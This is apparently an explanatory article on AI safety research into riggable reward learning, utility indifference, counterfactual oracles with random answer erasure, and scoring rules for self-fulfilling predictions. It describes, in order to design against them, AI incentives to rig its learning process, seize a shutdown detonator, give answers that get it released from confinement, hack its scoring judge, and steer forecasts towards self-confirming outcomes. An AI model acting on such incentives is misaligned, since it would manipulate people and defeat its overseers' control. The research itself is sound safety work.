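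The construction is easiest to follow with a single action. Write $h_0$ for the empty history, and let $\tau(a,o)=e_\rho(ao)-e_\rho(h_0)$ be the amount by which observation $o$, following action $a$, moves the average reward function. In a deterministic environment each action has one fixed response, $\mu(a)$. The new rule adds up the movements for every action the agent might take:

$$\eta'(\mu)=e_\rho(h_0)+\sum_a\tau(a,\mu(a)).$$

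The agent takes one action and sees one of these terms. If the new prior treats the responses to different actions as independent, the movements for each of the other actions average to zero because the process is unriggable. This leaves $e_\rho(ao)$, as the theorem requires.

For the child with the middle prior, the starting average is $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$, and each parent who says "banker" adds $\tfrac12(R_B-R_D)$ to it. An environment in which both would say "banker" therefore gets the reward function $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$, and one in which they disagree gets $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$. If the mother says "banker", these two environments are equally likely and their reward functions average to $R_B$, as they should. But $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$ subtracts points for success as a doctor, which neither parent asked for.

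Sometimes the proof also needs environments that can't exist. Armstrong and colleagues consider a variant in which the parents write down their answers in advance and the child sees both answers after choosing one parent. The child then knows which of the four environments it is in, so the rule above gives contradictory results. The theorem still holds if the set includes twelve more environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. The prior weights these environments so that these effects cancel out and the predicted observations stay the same.

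In the chess game, two of these extra environments, equally likely, are enough to make the process uninfluenceable, yet the agent still deliberately loses every game. In the first environment, the coin lands heads if the agent does nothing and tails if it makes the swap. In the second, the coin does the reverse. The agent therefore sees a fair coin whether or not it makes the swap. Assigning white's reward function to the first environment and black's to the second reproduces the original process exactly. In the first environment, for instance, doing nothing leads to heads and the swap leads to tails, but both lead to white's reward function.

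So whether a process counts as uninfluenceable depends on the prior's assumptions about actions the agent didn't take, and observation can't settle those. The same difficulty came up with Ann and Bob's party. *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, a 2017 post, uses a stricter definition. It allows a change of environment only if the new one is counterfactually equivalent to the old, which means roughly that other actions would have led to the same results in both. By that definition, a robot that learns from its own random choice of reward is influenceable.

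### Losing by every standard

Riggable processes can produce stranger behaviour. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother loses one point under either reward function. Asking the mother gives $10-1=9$, while asking the father gives 1 because the child then becomes a doctor. The child therefore asks the mother, even though asking the father would score one point more under either reward function (10 instead of 9 for a banker, 1 instead of 0 for a doctor).

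Armstrong and colleagues say that an agent sacrifices reward with certainty when it follows one policy even though another is guaranteed to do better according to every reward function the agent might learn. They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does this when it follows its best policy. With an unriggable process, the average reward function is the same under both policies, so a policy that does better by every candidate function also gets the higher score, and the agent would already have chosen it.

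A riggable process doesn't always lead to such a sacrifice. Without the one-point penalty, the child loses nothing by asking the mother. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another while preserving weighted averages, so an even mix of two functions becomes an even mix of their replacements. The theorem is that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling makes the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. Subtracting a point for asking the mother is one such relabelling.

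The proof constructs an example for any riggable process. At some point in the history, two actions $a$ and $a'$ must lead to different average reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$. The proof relabels the reward functions so that each one gives exactly one point more after $a'$ than after $a$, and nothing after any other action. The reward after $a$ can still be chosen separately for the two averages, so the new $R_1$ can give 1 after $a$ and 2 after $a'$, while the new $R_2$ gives $-1$ after $a$ and 0 after $a'$. Action $a$ leads to $R_1$ and a score of 1, while $a'$ leads to $R_2$ and a score of 0. The agent therefore picks $a$, although every reward function it could learn gives a higher reward for $a'$.

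A designer who can't predict which reward functions an agent will learn therefore has good reason to avoid riggable processes altogether. The theorem doesn't establish how often real reward functions are related in this way, but Armstrong and colleagues trained small gridworld agents that either waste steps asking questions whose answers they already know or refuse to ask at all.

Shah attributes the trouble to a fixed and imperfect update rule. For example, a robot might infer that Alice likes whichever fruit she eats. It can grip apples more easily, so it throws away the bananas, watches her eat an apple and concludes that she likes apples. This can happen even if Alice's preference is perfectly clear. Shah would train the update rule along with the policy, as researchers do in assistance games. In these games, the agent maximises expected reward under a prior over what the person wants,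 so it gains from accurate information. Shah adds that things can still go wrong if that prior or update rule is misspecified. Everitt and colleagues see a similar problem in inferring the intended reward directly.

### The counterfactual construction

The other option is to keep the imperfect rule and apply it to a history the agent didn't choose. In Alice's case, the robot would apply the rule to what would have happened if the robot had stood still and left both fruits on the table.

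Armstrong and colleagues do this for any learning process $\rho$ and any default policy. For each environment, take every history the default might produce there, look up what $\rho$ would have learned from it, and average:

$$P(R\mid\eta_{\text{safe}},\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi_{\text{safe}},\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n,\rho).$$

This is a rule from environments to reward functions, which is what the definition of uninfluenceable asks for. The new learning process combines it with the agent's beliefs about the environment:

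$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho_{\text{safe}})=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta_{\text{safe}},\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi).$$

The first formula depends on the default policy, the environment and the old process, but not on the agent's actual actions. Those actions enter only the second formula, as part of the evidence about $\mu$. No policy can change the expected value of a Bayesian belief, so the expected probability of each reward function is $\sum_\mu P(\mu\mid\xi)\,P(R\mid\eta_{\text{safe}},\mu)$ whatever the agent does.

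If the default is to ask the mother, her answer settles the career. A child who knows she would say "banker" can start on that career without asking anyone. Under the middle prior, the father's answer carries no information about the mother's, so a child who asks only him remains undecided. The choice of default matters a great deal, because the father's answer would settle the career if the default were to ask him.

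Suppose the default in the chess game is to do nothing, and the two possible environments are the ordinary ones, in which the coin lands heads or tails regardless of the swap. If the agent makes the swap and sees heads, it knows that under the default it would have played white and wanted white to win. It is playing white, so it has to win the game, and the swap has gained it nothing.

How well the construction works depends on this set of environments. With the two invented ones from before, it again gives white's reward function in the first and black's in the second, and the agent goes back to throwing games. If the prior contains just one environment with a random coin, the construction averages over both outcomes and leaves each reward function at 1/2 even after the flip, so the agent scores the same whoever wins. Designers therefore need environments that include the facts behind people's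 feedback and correctly describe what feedback those facts would have led to under the default policy.

Armstrong and colleagues also give an algebraic method that makes a process unriggable by adding a correction after each action. Suppose the agent always learns $R$ after action $a$, but learns $R$ or $R'$ with equal chance after action $a'$, and the default is $a$. The expected result should then be $R$ after either action, so the method adds $\tfrac12R-\tfrac12R'$ to whatever the agent learns after $a'$. The agent ends up with either $\tfrac32R-\tfrac12R'$ or $\tfrac12R+\tfrac12R'$, and in the first case it has a reason to lower $R'$. The method also doesn't help with the chess game, which was already unriggable and so gets a correction of zero.

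### Earlier indifference methods

The construction grew out of attempts to make an agent indifferent to particular events. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a guard who can blow up a misbehaving AI. An AI that planned to defect would first seize the detonator. Armstrong proposed changing its utility function so that it no longer cares whether a chance event, which sets off the explosives, takes place. Let $E_1$ be the worlds with a given past in which the event happens, $E_0$ the worlds with the same past in which it doesn't, and $U$ the expected utility within each group. In the worlds of $E_1$, the new utility is

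$$v=u-U(E_1)+U(E_0).$$

Both groups now have the same expected utility, so the AI has no reason to make the event more or less likely. Nobody has to understand $u$ to make this change.

Armstrong's 2015 paper applies the idea to changes of goal. When people switch the agent from utility $u$ to utility $v$, it receives a compensatory reward equal to what it could have expected under $u$ minus what it now expects under $v$. This makes it indifferent to the switch, as in the vase example with the user's override. It is also just as short-sighted, and would give up anything it will value later for a tiny gain now. It has no incentive to learn what people will want, and adding one would break its indifference.

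Armstrong published the counterfactual version in June 2017, but had earlier called the idea stratification. At first, the default was a null action or the AI turning itself off. *Stratified learning and action* points out that the default could also be a policy devoted entirely to learning human values. The agent would then act on the values it would have learned under that policy, without having to follow the policy.

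Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, work through a version for a single event. A robot at a concert hands out wristbands to adults and later serves drinks. It gets a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses a point for serving someone without one. It also loses a point whenever it asks for ID, or when a human check, done 1% of the time, finds a mistake. Half the guests are adults, and the robot can judge age by appearance with two-thirds accuracy. The robot gives everybody a wristband because it expects to earn 0.99 points per guest that way, compared with about 0.50 if it gave them only to guests who look old enough.

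With the repair, the reward for giving a guest a drink depends on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for ID. That depends only on the guest's age, which the robot can't change. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults. The default is itself a poor policy, with an expected score of $-1$, but the robot never has to follow it.

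Unlike the earlier methods, the 2017 construction covers whole learning processes as well as single events. It also gives the agent a reason to find out what people would have said, whereas compensation for a switch only stops the agent from interfering. But Armstrong and O'Rourke note that a policy counterfactual isn't useful to people who want an event to control the agent in the actual world. An agent with compensated goals, by contrast, changes course when people tell it to.

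### Changes while the agent is running

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a general form of this drawback, which is that a learning process humans can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. In the vase example from the previous section, if the user adds a penalty for broken vases only after seeing one break, the agent's conduct affects whether the final reward function contains the penalty. That makes the process riggable, even though the user has learned something true without being manipulated. The definition doesn't distinguish between learning from watching the agent and being misled by it.

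*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that designers can clearly do better than fixing a reward function before the agent learns about its environment, and that updating it continuously would reduce how much they must get right in advance. Designers could respond to the agent's behavior, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

Designers who want an unriggable process give up much of this flexibility and must decide a lot in advance. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent" that the agent can apply to the world, a problem Armstrong and colleagues leave aside. They suggest looking for compromise processes that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and to modify while the agent runs.

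## The scoring-rule derivation of the counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle earns reward only when no one reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe the design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* and derive what such an oracle will answer.

The derivation starts from a deliberately pessimistic model, in which at least one of the oracle's possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement, and the oracle gets the highest possible reward if it is released. Any oracle intelligent enough to find that answer will give it. Shutting the oracle down before anyone reads its answer would remove this incentive, but then the oracle would have no reason to answer well.

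### A random erasure and an automatic judge

An episode with a counterfactual oracle runs as follows:

1. Someone asks about a measurable quantity $F$, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer $o$.
2. A random draw decides, with some small probability, to erase the answer.
3. After an erasure, no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of $F$ from a source that the designers chose in advance, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
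4. Without an erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle now gains nothing from an answer that would get it released. If the draw erases the answer, nobody reads it and the judge scores it as a forecast, probably a very poor one. If people read the answer, the oracle's reward is already fixed at zero.

### Rewarding an honest forecast

The judge needs a formula that makes the true expected value the best answer. A proper scoring rule $S(F,o)$ is a reward for forecasts whose expected value is highest at $o=\mathbb{E}(F)$. Any differentiable, strictly convex function $g$ (one that always curves upwards) gives such a rule:

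$$S_g(F,o)=g(o)+(F-o)\,g'(o).$$

Let $m=\mathbb{E}(F)$. The expected score is $g(o)+(m-o)g'(o)$, which is the height at $m$ of the tangent to $g$ at $o$. Because $g$ is strictly convex, it lies above this tangent everywhere except at $o$, so the expected score is less than $g(m)$ unless $o=m$.

For the quadratic case, take $g(o)=o^2$. Then

$$S_g(F,o)=o^2+2o(F-o)=F^2-(F-o)^2.$$

If the forecaster can't affect $F$, it can't affect the $F^2$ term either, and dropping that term leaves the squared-error penalty $-(F-o)^2$. Its expected value is $-\mathrm{Var}(F)-(m-o)^2$, which is again highest at $o=m$.

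This derivation fails if the forecast can affect $F$. In the extreme case where the forecast always comes true, $F=o$ and the squared error is zero for every answer, so the penalty doesn't favour any answer over another. The version with the $F^2$ term is worse, because its value is then $o^2$, which favours the available forecast with the largest magnitude.

### Why the best answer leaves out the reader

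Let $I_E$ be 1 if the erasure $E$ happens and 0 otherwise. The oracle's reward is $I_E\,S(F,o)$, and its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[I_E\,S(F,o)]=P(E)\;\mathbb{E}[S(F,o)\mid E].$$

The draw ignores the answer, so $P(E)$ is a constant and has no effect on which answer is best. And because nobody reads an erased answer, it has no influence on the outcome:

$$\mathbb{E}(F\mid E,o)=\mathbb{E}(F\mid E)\quad\text{for every } o.$$

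In the erased episodes, the oracle is forecasting something it can't affect, so its best answer under a proper scoring rule is $o=\mathbb{E}(F\mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ when nobody reads the forecast. This result is the same whether the draw erases one answer in ten or one in a million, although a real system needs enough erasures to learn from.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a trusted system that predicts a share price of zero, which ruins the company and makes the prediction accurate. Suppose the price would average 100 without a forecast, with a standard deviation of 10, and that publishing a forecast of 100 wouldn't change this. An ordinary oracle has an expected squared error of 100 if it forecasts 100, and no error if it forecasts zero and bankrupts the company. For a counterfactual oracle with a 1% chance of erasure, the expected penalty is $0.01\times(100^2+10^2)=101$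 for forecasting zero and 1 for forecasting 100.

### Longer answers

The same erasure can cover many questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke add up the scores,

$$R=I_E\big(S(F_1,o_1)+\dots+S(F_m,o_m)\big),$$

and because an erased answer affects none of the outcomes, the oracle does best by getting each forecast right separately. The proof puts no limit on how much the oracle may write. The low-bandwidth oracle, a second design in their paper, does need such a limit, because people read its answers before it gets its reward. Its designers have to restrict it to a short list of answers that they believe are safe.

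An oracle can also name the most likely outcome and give its probability. Let $X$ be the uncertain result, $x$ the outcome the oracle names and $o$ the probability it reports. The reward is $I_E\,S_g(I_{X=x},o)$, where $I_{X=x}$ is 1 if the named outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and $g$ is now increasing as well as convex. For any $x$ it names, the oracle does best to report $p_x$, the true probability of $x$ given erasure, and its expected score is then $g(p_x)$. Since $g$ is increasing, the oracle should name the outcome with the largest $p_x$.

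If three outcomes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then $g(o)=o^2$ gives expected scores of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the oracle names the first. The designers can't drop the $F^2$ term here, because the plain squared-error penalty would give expected scores of $-p_x(1-p_x)$, or $-0.25$, $-0.21$ and $-0.16$, and the oracle would name the least likely outcome. It could also get a perfect score by naming an impossible outcome and reporting a probability of zero.

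### What the proof assumes

The oracle must not be able to predict when an erasure will happen. When people are going to read the answer, every answer gets zero reward, so the reward doesn't favour a true answer over a dangerous one. If erasures happened only at weekends, the oracle could say anything on a weekday without affecting its reward. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, a post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, recommends choosing the cases to score at random after the system has responded. If the system can't predict the choice, the scored cases can't differ noticeably from the rest, so good behaviour on them carries over to the others, but only statistically. With a 1% chance of erasure, a disastrous answer that the oracle gives only once will probably reach a reader.

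The draw must also be independent of the oracle's output. The squared-error score is never positive, so an oracle that could influence the draw would avoid erasure to guarantee a score of zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that nobody, including the oracle, can manipulate the judge. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post that restates the design in machine-learning terms, proposes locking the answer away until the true value is known and then computing a simple distance between the two. One commenter objected that a physical machine still has to compute that distance, and that making the machine hard to hack is the old problem of confining an AI. The post's author had expected these precautions to rule out hacking but came to doubt it. A model that minimises the true distance and a model that minimises the distance the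 machine reports behave identically until the second finds a way to hack the machine, so training can't separate them. Even the first model could reduce the distance by changing the outcome it was asked to predict, if it ever escaped confinement. The proof shows that the oracle gains nothing by influencing people through what they read, but it doesn't cover these other channels, which engineers would have to block.

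The reward must also be confined to one episode. If the oracle cared about later rewards, it could use an answer that people do read to make future questions easier, and the later rewards would outweigh getting none now. Designers can specify a reward that stops at the end of the episode, but a trained model may not pursue it. One commenter on the post describes a training procedure that keeps a model unchanged after a success and scrambles its parameters after a failure. Each update depends on only one episode, yet the models that last are the ones whose behaviour makes later episodes succeed too. Others replied that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model in small steps, should push against giving up accuracy now for accuracy later. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes think it at least plausible that training produces oracles that treat each prediction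 in isolation, but they don't know how to make this more likely.

Finally, the question must still get an answer when the forecast is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. If doctors would try the treatment only after reading a favourable forecast, an erasure would mean no trial, and the judge would have nothing to compare the forecast with. The doctors therefore have to commit to testing the treatment after any erasure. This limits the questions people can sensibly ask, since some tests are too expensive or too dangerous to run without seeing the forecast. The doctors also may not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because its answer could affect the outcome.

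*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that moves the erasure into the oracle's model of the world. The oracle chooses the answer that best fits a simulated world where people always see a blank screen, while in the real world they read every answer. This makes learning difficult, because the oracle must predict how people react to a blank screen without ever having observed them do so. Erasing some real answers, as a form of exploration, would provide the missing data. Past episodes in which people read an answer to an unrelated question might also provide it, because that answer told them no more about the present question than a blank screen would have.

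### Prediction without a utility function

Christiano asked whether a plain sequence predictor would work without a reward. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, shows that one would. The predictor receives observations $o_0,o_1,\dots$ and must make a prediction $p_n$ of the next observation, $o_n$. Its record so far is $h_{n-1}=o_0p_1o_1\dots p_{n-1}o_{n-1}$. Whenever an erasure occurs, a special message $e$ is added to the record before the next observation.

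The predictor's task is always to give the best prediction of $o_n$ given $h_{n-1}e$, as if the erasure message had just arrived. If no information leaks out of an erased prediction, then for any two predictions $p_n$ and $p_n'$

$$P(o_n\mid h_{n-1}\,e\,p_n)=P(o_n\mid h_{n-1}\,e\,p_n').$$

This is the independence condition from the scoring-rule proof, now for the whole distribution instead of the average.

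A hypothetical service forecasts traffic on a bridge and puts the forecast on a sign. On 900 mornings drivers saw the sign, and on 100 mornings it stayed blank. The counterfactual predictor uses the blank mornings to estimate what tomorrow's traffic would be if the sign stayed blank, and the service displays that estimate. A predictor that does not assume a blank sign has to find a number that is still right after drivers have reacted to it.

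Armstrong suggests making both predictions and comparing them, since the gap indicates how far publication could shift the outcome. This comparison would be a useful warning, but it requires running the kind of predictor that the erasures were supposed to replace.

Removing the reward doesn't determine what a trained system has learned. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical data, in which its predictions never affected anything. It could have learned to predict the world as it will be, or the world as it would be without its prediction. Both fit the data equally well, and they differ only once people start reading the output.

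Armstrong also extends the method to agents that act. Let $a$ be an action, $\hat a$ a default action, $b$ the variables that the designers don't want the agent to exploit, and $S$ a score for the result. The agent picks the $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_{\beta}P(b=\beta\mid \hat a,h_{n-1})\;\mathbb{E}[S(o_n,a)\mid b=\beta,a,h_{n-1}].$$

The first factor gives $b$ the values it would have had under the default, and the second scores the actual action. In the earlier social media feed example, if $b$ is the user's opinions and the default is to show calm posts, provocative posts score 35 instead of 50. If $b$ is the weight on each candidate reward function, the formula is essentially the counterfactual construction for learning processes. The oracle is the case where $b$ is whether people read the prediction.

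The formula works only if every value of $b$ that can occur under the default can also occur under the other actions. Estimating it from raw data is also risky, because users whose opinions stay calm through weeks of provocative posts are probably unusual, and their clicks may be a poor guide to other users' clicks.

### A forecast for a world without the forecast

Whether people want to know $\mathbb{E}(F\mid E)$ depends on the question. Suppose a town asks how many residents next week's flood will trap. Without a forecast the number would be 200, and a published forecast of $o$ prompts $o$ people to leave, so $200-o$ remain. The counterfactual oracle answers 200, and everyone leaves. The forecast is then wrong, but no one is trapped, as the town hoped. The only forecast that stays accurate after publication is 100, and it leaves 100 people in the flood.

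*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives an example of the opposite problem. A startup founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. A forecast of either 10% or 90% would become accurate once announced. So would a forecast of 80%, but only precariously. Suppose the chance would be 30% if nobody saw a forecast. If the founder reads "30%" and uses it to decide whether to mortgage her house, she is relying on the odds for a company whose investors saw no forecast.

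Heitzig turns this into a general objection. People who read the answer know that the premise "nobody reads this" is false, and they knew it would be false when they asked. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the oracle has described a situation other than the one they are in. This happened in Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy experiment, where the oracle learned to predict almost perfectly what would happen if nobody read its forecast, but stayed wrong about what happened when the forecast was published.

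One reply is that a forecast that stays accurate after publication can be far less useful than a counterfactual one. *Predicting perverse donors* imagines a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but asks the charity to predict the gift, and then gives £1 less than whatever it predicts. The only accurate prediction is zero, and the charity gets nothing. A counterfactual forecast of £1,000,000 would be wrong by only £1. If the donor instead gives £1 more than predicted, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The charity learns nothing from either accurate prediction about how generous the donor was to begin with.

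Armstrong adds that the counterfactual answer is easier to interpret. It is what would have happened if nobody had seen the prediction, so its definition is not circular. Finding a self-confirming prediction, by contrast, requires a very good understanding of how the world reacts to predictions. The flood warning works because the town knows what its starting point is and can plan around it.

This reply is most convincing when reading the forecast changes behaviour only a little, or in ways the reader can foresee. *Predicting perverse donors* also describes the owner of a company with \$100,000 in yearly profit who reads a forecast of \$10 million. The owner searches the company's projects for one that could earn that much, finds a huge gamble and puts all the money into it. After a reaction like that, a forecast of what the company would earn if no one read the forecast is of little use.

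Sometimes the reader needs only a ranking. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if publishing the oracle's answer doesn't change which answer is best. For example, a publisher who asks which of ten novels will sell most may raise the winner's sales by announcing it, without changing which novel wins. The counterfactual oracle then names the right novel even if its sales figure is too low.

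Designers could also choose a hidden-answer world closer to the reader's own. Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the oracle's forecast with one from a simpler, fixed system and asking what would happen if people read that. The founder would then learn her chances with investors who had seen some forecast, though not the one she received. Rubi and Johannes are less hopeful about imagining a world where oracles can't exist, since it might be too different from ours to be informative, and nobody knows how to train an oracle on it.

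Heitzig would have the oracle still account for readers' reactions, but report a set of probabilities. In Heitzig's view, there are often several self-consistent forecasts, and a capable system could learn to exploit whichever rule picks among them. Heitzig's oracle reports the smallest set that exactly matches the outcomes readers could bring about by acting on any part of it. For simple questions, under a mild assumption about how people react, this set is an interval from the no-information probability to the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasting would reach from there. With the founder's assumed 30%, the interval runs from 10% to 30%. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling value would report 10% to 90%, which is more even-handed but much less useful to her.

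If the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, Heitzig's set contains only one number, the same one a counterfactual oracle would give. If it does, the set still includes the no-information probability, which is the probability of the outcome when nobody reads the forecast. But Heitzig acknowledges that sets are hard to elicit with proper scoring rules, so a designer who switches to sets can't rely on the short proof that honesty is the best policy when reporting a single number.

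## Formal results on predictions that change what they predict

A counterfactual oracle is scored only on answers that nobody reads. If it were also scored on answers that people read, every question could count towards training, and its forecasts would describe the world in which people have read them. But those forecasts would also help bring about the outcomes used to score them.

### Fixed points

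Let $p$ be the probability that a forecaster reports for some event, and $f(p)$ the probability of the event once people have read the report. A fixed point is a report with $f(p)=p$, which stays accurate after it has had its effect. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and

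$$f(p)=p-\tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Any of these forecasts would be accurate, but the bank's customers would much prefer the first.

If $f$ is continuous, it has at least one fixed point. It has exactly one if any change in the forecast changes the outcome by at most $c$ times as much, for some constant $c < 1$. Oesterheld and colleagues count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, because a reader can then rely on the number. Even when there is only one fixed point, a different forecast may get a better expected score under an ordinary proper scoring rule.

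### A proper scoring rule that rewards steering

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models forecasts that pull the outcome towards themselves. A forecast of high inflation can do this by prompting people to buy before prices rise. Suppose inflation would be high with probability 0.7 if the forecaster reported 0.7, and that any other report moves the probability 40% of the way towards it:

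$$f(p)=0.7+0.4\,(p-0.7).$$

The only fixed point is 0.7. The expected squared-error penalty for reporting it is $0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2=0.21$. If the forecaster reports certainty instead, the probability of high inflation rises to 0.82 and the expected penalty falls to $0.18\times1^2=0.18$. Certainty is the best report here, even though it is 18 percentage points too high.

The scoring-rule formula from the previous section explains why. With $f(p)$ as the true probability, the expected score is $g(p)+(f(p)-p)\,g'(p)$, and its derivative is

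$$f'(p)\,g'(p)+(f(p)-p)\,g''(p).$$

At a fixed point the second term is zero. The first term is the gain from nudging the outcome, and unless it also happens to be zero, the forecaster does better by moving away from the fixed point. Setting the derivative to zero gives the error of the best report, as long as that report lies strictly between 0 and 1:

$$|p-f(p)|=|f'(p)|\;\frac{|g'(p)|}{g''(p)}.$$

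For the squared-error penalty, this is $|f'(p)|\times|p-\tfrac12|$. The error therefore grows with the forecaster's influence and with the confidence of the forecast.

Chan proves that in this model no strictly proper scoring rule makes the honest report optimal, unless the honest probability is 0, ½ or 1. Fining the forecaster after a failed audit reduces the distortion, and combining such fines with a flat payment would remove it entirely. However, the auditor needs some idea of the true probability, and Chan leaves open how to fine an algorithm.

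### Near-honest rules for two outcomes

The error formula suggests choosing a $g$ whose slope is small compared with its curvature. If $g'(p)=e^{Kp}$, the ratio $g'/g''$ is $1/K$ everywhere. The error with this choice is at most $L/K$ if the slope of $f$ never exceeds $L$ in size, so designers who know $L$ can make the error as small as they like by raising $K$. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules of this kind to prove their result for two outcomes.

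This accuracy guarantee requires very uneven stakes. Suppose $L=0.5$ and the designers want an error of at most one percentage point, so $K=50$. The penalty for a small misreport is proportional to $g''(p)$, so it is $e^{50/6}$, or about 4,000, times higher near two-thirds than near one-half. Training on this score would put little pressure on a model to be accurate near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every rule with this kind of accuracy guarantee, the stakes become exponentially more uneven as the permitted error shrinks.

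The rule also makes the forecaster prefer some fixed points to others. Since $g$ increases with $p$, the best report is close to the largest fixed point, which in the newspaper example means announcing a 90% chance of a bank run. Reversing the rule would favour 10%, but then the designers would have to know in advance whether the higher or lower fixed point is better.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee even nearly honest reports if the designers know only a bound on the influence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any proper scoring rule, there is some $f$ within the bound for which every optimal report is off by at least a certain amount, which is proportional to the influence when the influence is weak. This is because a forecast can move in several directions, and no convex function is curved enough relative to its slope in all of them at once.

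They also simulated the ordinary quadratic rule in 948 randomly generated worlds with five outcomes. The best report was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities. These worlds were simple, with linear reactions, so the figure is only a rough guide to the size of the problem.

### A forecast for each response

Another approach is to make a separate forecast for each way readers might respond. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use the example of officials who impose social distancing if a forecast puts the probability of many Covid cases above 50%. There will be many cases without distancing and few with it, so no single forecast can be right, but a pair of forecasts, one for each response, can be. This works if the forecasts affect the outcome only through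 the responses they cover.

The forecaster can still gain by influencing which response people choose. Suppose project A succeeds with probability 50% and project B with 25%, and a manager picks whichever has the better forecast. With honest forecasts, the manager picks A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely claims that A has only a 20% chance, the manager picks B, so the claim about A is never tested and the expected error falls to 0.1875.

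*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes this gain by having two or more predictors compete. With two predictors, each is scored on its own accuracy minus its rival's, so an easier project helps both equally and the gain cancels. If the manager uses the more favourable forecast for each project, an honest rival can also get A chosen despite the lie. The liar's expected error is then 0.34 and the rival's is 0.25, so the liar loses by 0.09. In Hudson's toy experiments, models trained this way became more accurate about all the available actions, while models trained individually manipulated the choice. The proof assumes that the predictors all know the true probabilities and reach an equilibrium, in which none can gain by changing only its own report.

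Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies for a single forecaster. One rewards it according to how well the decision turns out for the manager, plus a small bonus for accuracy. This requires writing down what the manager wants. The other subtracts an estimate of how unpredictable the outcome was, so that easy projects give no advantage. That estimate needs at least two outcomes for each response, but a question about whether a particular bank will fail next week has only one.

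### Letting the forecast follow the outcome

A training procedure can also reach fixed points without rewarding any of them. Oesterheld and colleagues describe one that improves the forecast while holding the current outcome probabilities fixed, then publishes the new forecast and repeats. With a strictly proper scoring rule, each round gives $p_{t+1}=f(p_t)$, because the best forecast of a fixed probability is that probability.

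In the newspaper example, a first forecast of 50% leads to 47.6%, and later rounds fall towards 10%. A first forecast of 70% leads to 71.8%, and later rounds rise towards 90%. The procedure never compares the two results, so it does not favour the one that is easier to predict. But the arbitrary choice of first forecast still determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

The separation may not hold in real training. Hudson points out that selection between models, or a model that has learned to search over its own possible outputs, could bring back the incentive to steer. Some researchers have therefore looked for designs that keep the consequences of every answer out of training.

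### Asking about a world without the predictor

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains data and estimates probabilities but is meant to have no goals. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, such as those about elections, the paper suggests asking the system about a simulated world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect on anything else. Like an erased answer, such a forecast leaves out the effect of publication, but this method doesn't require hiding any answers.

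The scenario may contradict the predictor's training data. A capable predictor will have been trained on articles about itself and about people who acted on its forecasts. If designers simply condition on the statement "this system does not exist", the predictor has to infer an explanation that fits both the statement and the articles.

Suppose that after reading everything, the oracle gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the articles are about a rival's system under the wrong name, and 1 in 10,000 that they are a hoax. Conditioning rules out the ordinary explanation and scales up the other two, to about 91% and 9%. The election forecast would then describe a world the designers didn't want forecast, either one with a different influential oracle or one in which newspapers invent stories on a large scale.

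Asking what would follow if someone intervened to withhold this one answer avoids this problem, because the predictor's beliefs about the past, including that it exists, stay the same. Erasure also avoids it, because the episodes with hidden answers really happen. Heitzig's objection, that the forecast describes a situation its reader isn't in, applies to all three methods.

### Training on a fixed dataset

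A later version of Scientist AI answers questions about the world in which people do read its output. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, train a predictor $Q$ to approximate a Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n),$$

where $P_0$ is a prior over possible worlds and $D_n$ is a dataset of $n$ records. The records distinguish facts from claims. A web page saying that the Earth is flat enters the dataset as the fact that someone wrote this, and the predictor has to judge separately whether it is true. The aim is for it to explain what people say instead of imitating them.

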